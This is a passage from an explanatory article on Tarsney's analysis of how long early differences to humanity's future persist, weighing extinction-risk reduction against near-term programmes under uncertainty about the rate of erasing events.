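| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 460,000 years | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 4.6 million years | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.12 | 46 million years | 1.45 billion | 83 million years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.7 | 494 million years | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 10 billion years |

With space settlement, reducing extinction risk is the better choice if events that would erase its effect happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. Without space settlement, the threshold is about once in 80 million years. That second figure depends heavily on Tarsney's deliberately cautious inputs. If a million dollars raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and future Earth supported 100 times as much value as today, it would be about once in 170 years.

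If nobody can reduce r below 1 in a million a year, nearly all the value of an early difference arrives within about 5 million years, whether or not humanity settles space. A set of values that could in principle last a trillion years would then be worth hardly more than one that could last 10 million. Better archives wouldn't change this unless they also prevented the events that erase the difference.

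Tarsney gives several reasons r might stay high. Settling space protects against asteroids and volcanoes but offers limited protection against dangerous AI or engineered diseases. Most of the risks that worry people now were unimaginable a century ago, so future technology may create new risks as fast as people remove old ones. On the other hand, he sees no clear reason to rule out a rate below 1 in 10²⁰ a year, which would be negligible until the stars burn out.

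He also suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for human survival. People can reverse a reform, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails, but extinction is much harder to undo. This counts against assuming that any political victory today will matter for millions of years. AGI-based lock-in is supposed to make reversal difficult, so the argument for it depends on r being far lower than it has been for ordinary reforms.

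Uncertainty about r raises the expected duration of an early difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that erasing events happen once in a million years on average and a 10% chance that they happen once in a billion. An early difference then lasts about 100 million years on average, and 99% of that average comes from the less likely case. If 10 million years passed without such an event, an observer who started with those odds could be more than 99.9% sure that the lower rate was correct.

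The same effect makes Tarsney's extinction project better than the health programme after all. Even a one in a million chance that humanity settles space and has a rate no higher than 1 in a million a year makes the project worth at least 47 times as much. He is uneasy about basing a decision on such small probabilities, though he doesn't reject doing so. He tentatively concludes that people who care about the long run should probably think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions, unless they give substantial probability to extremely low rates.
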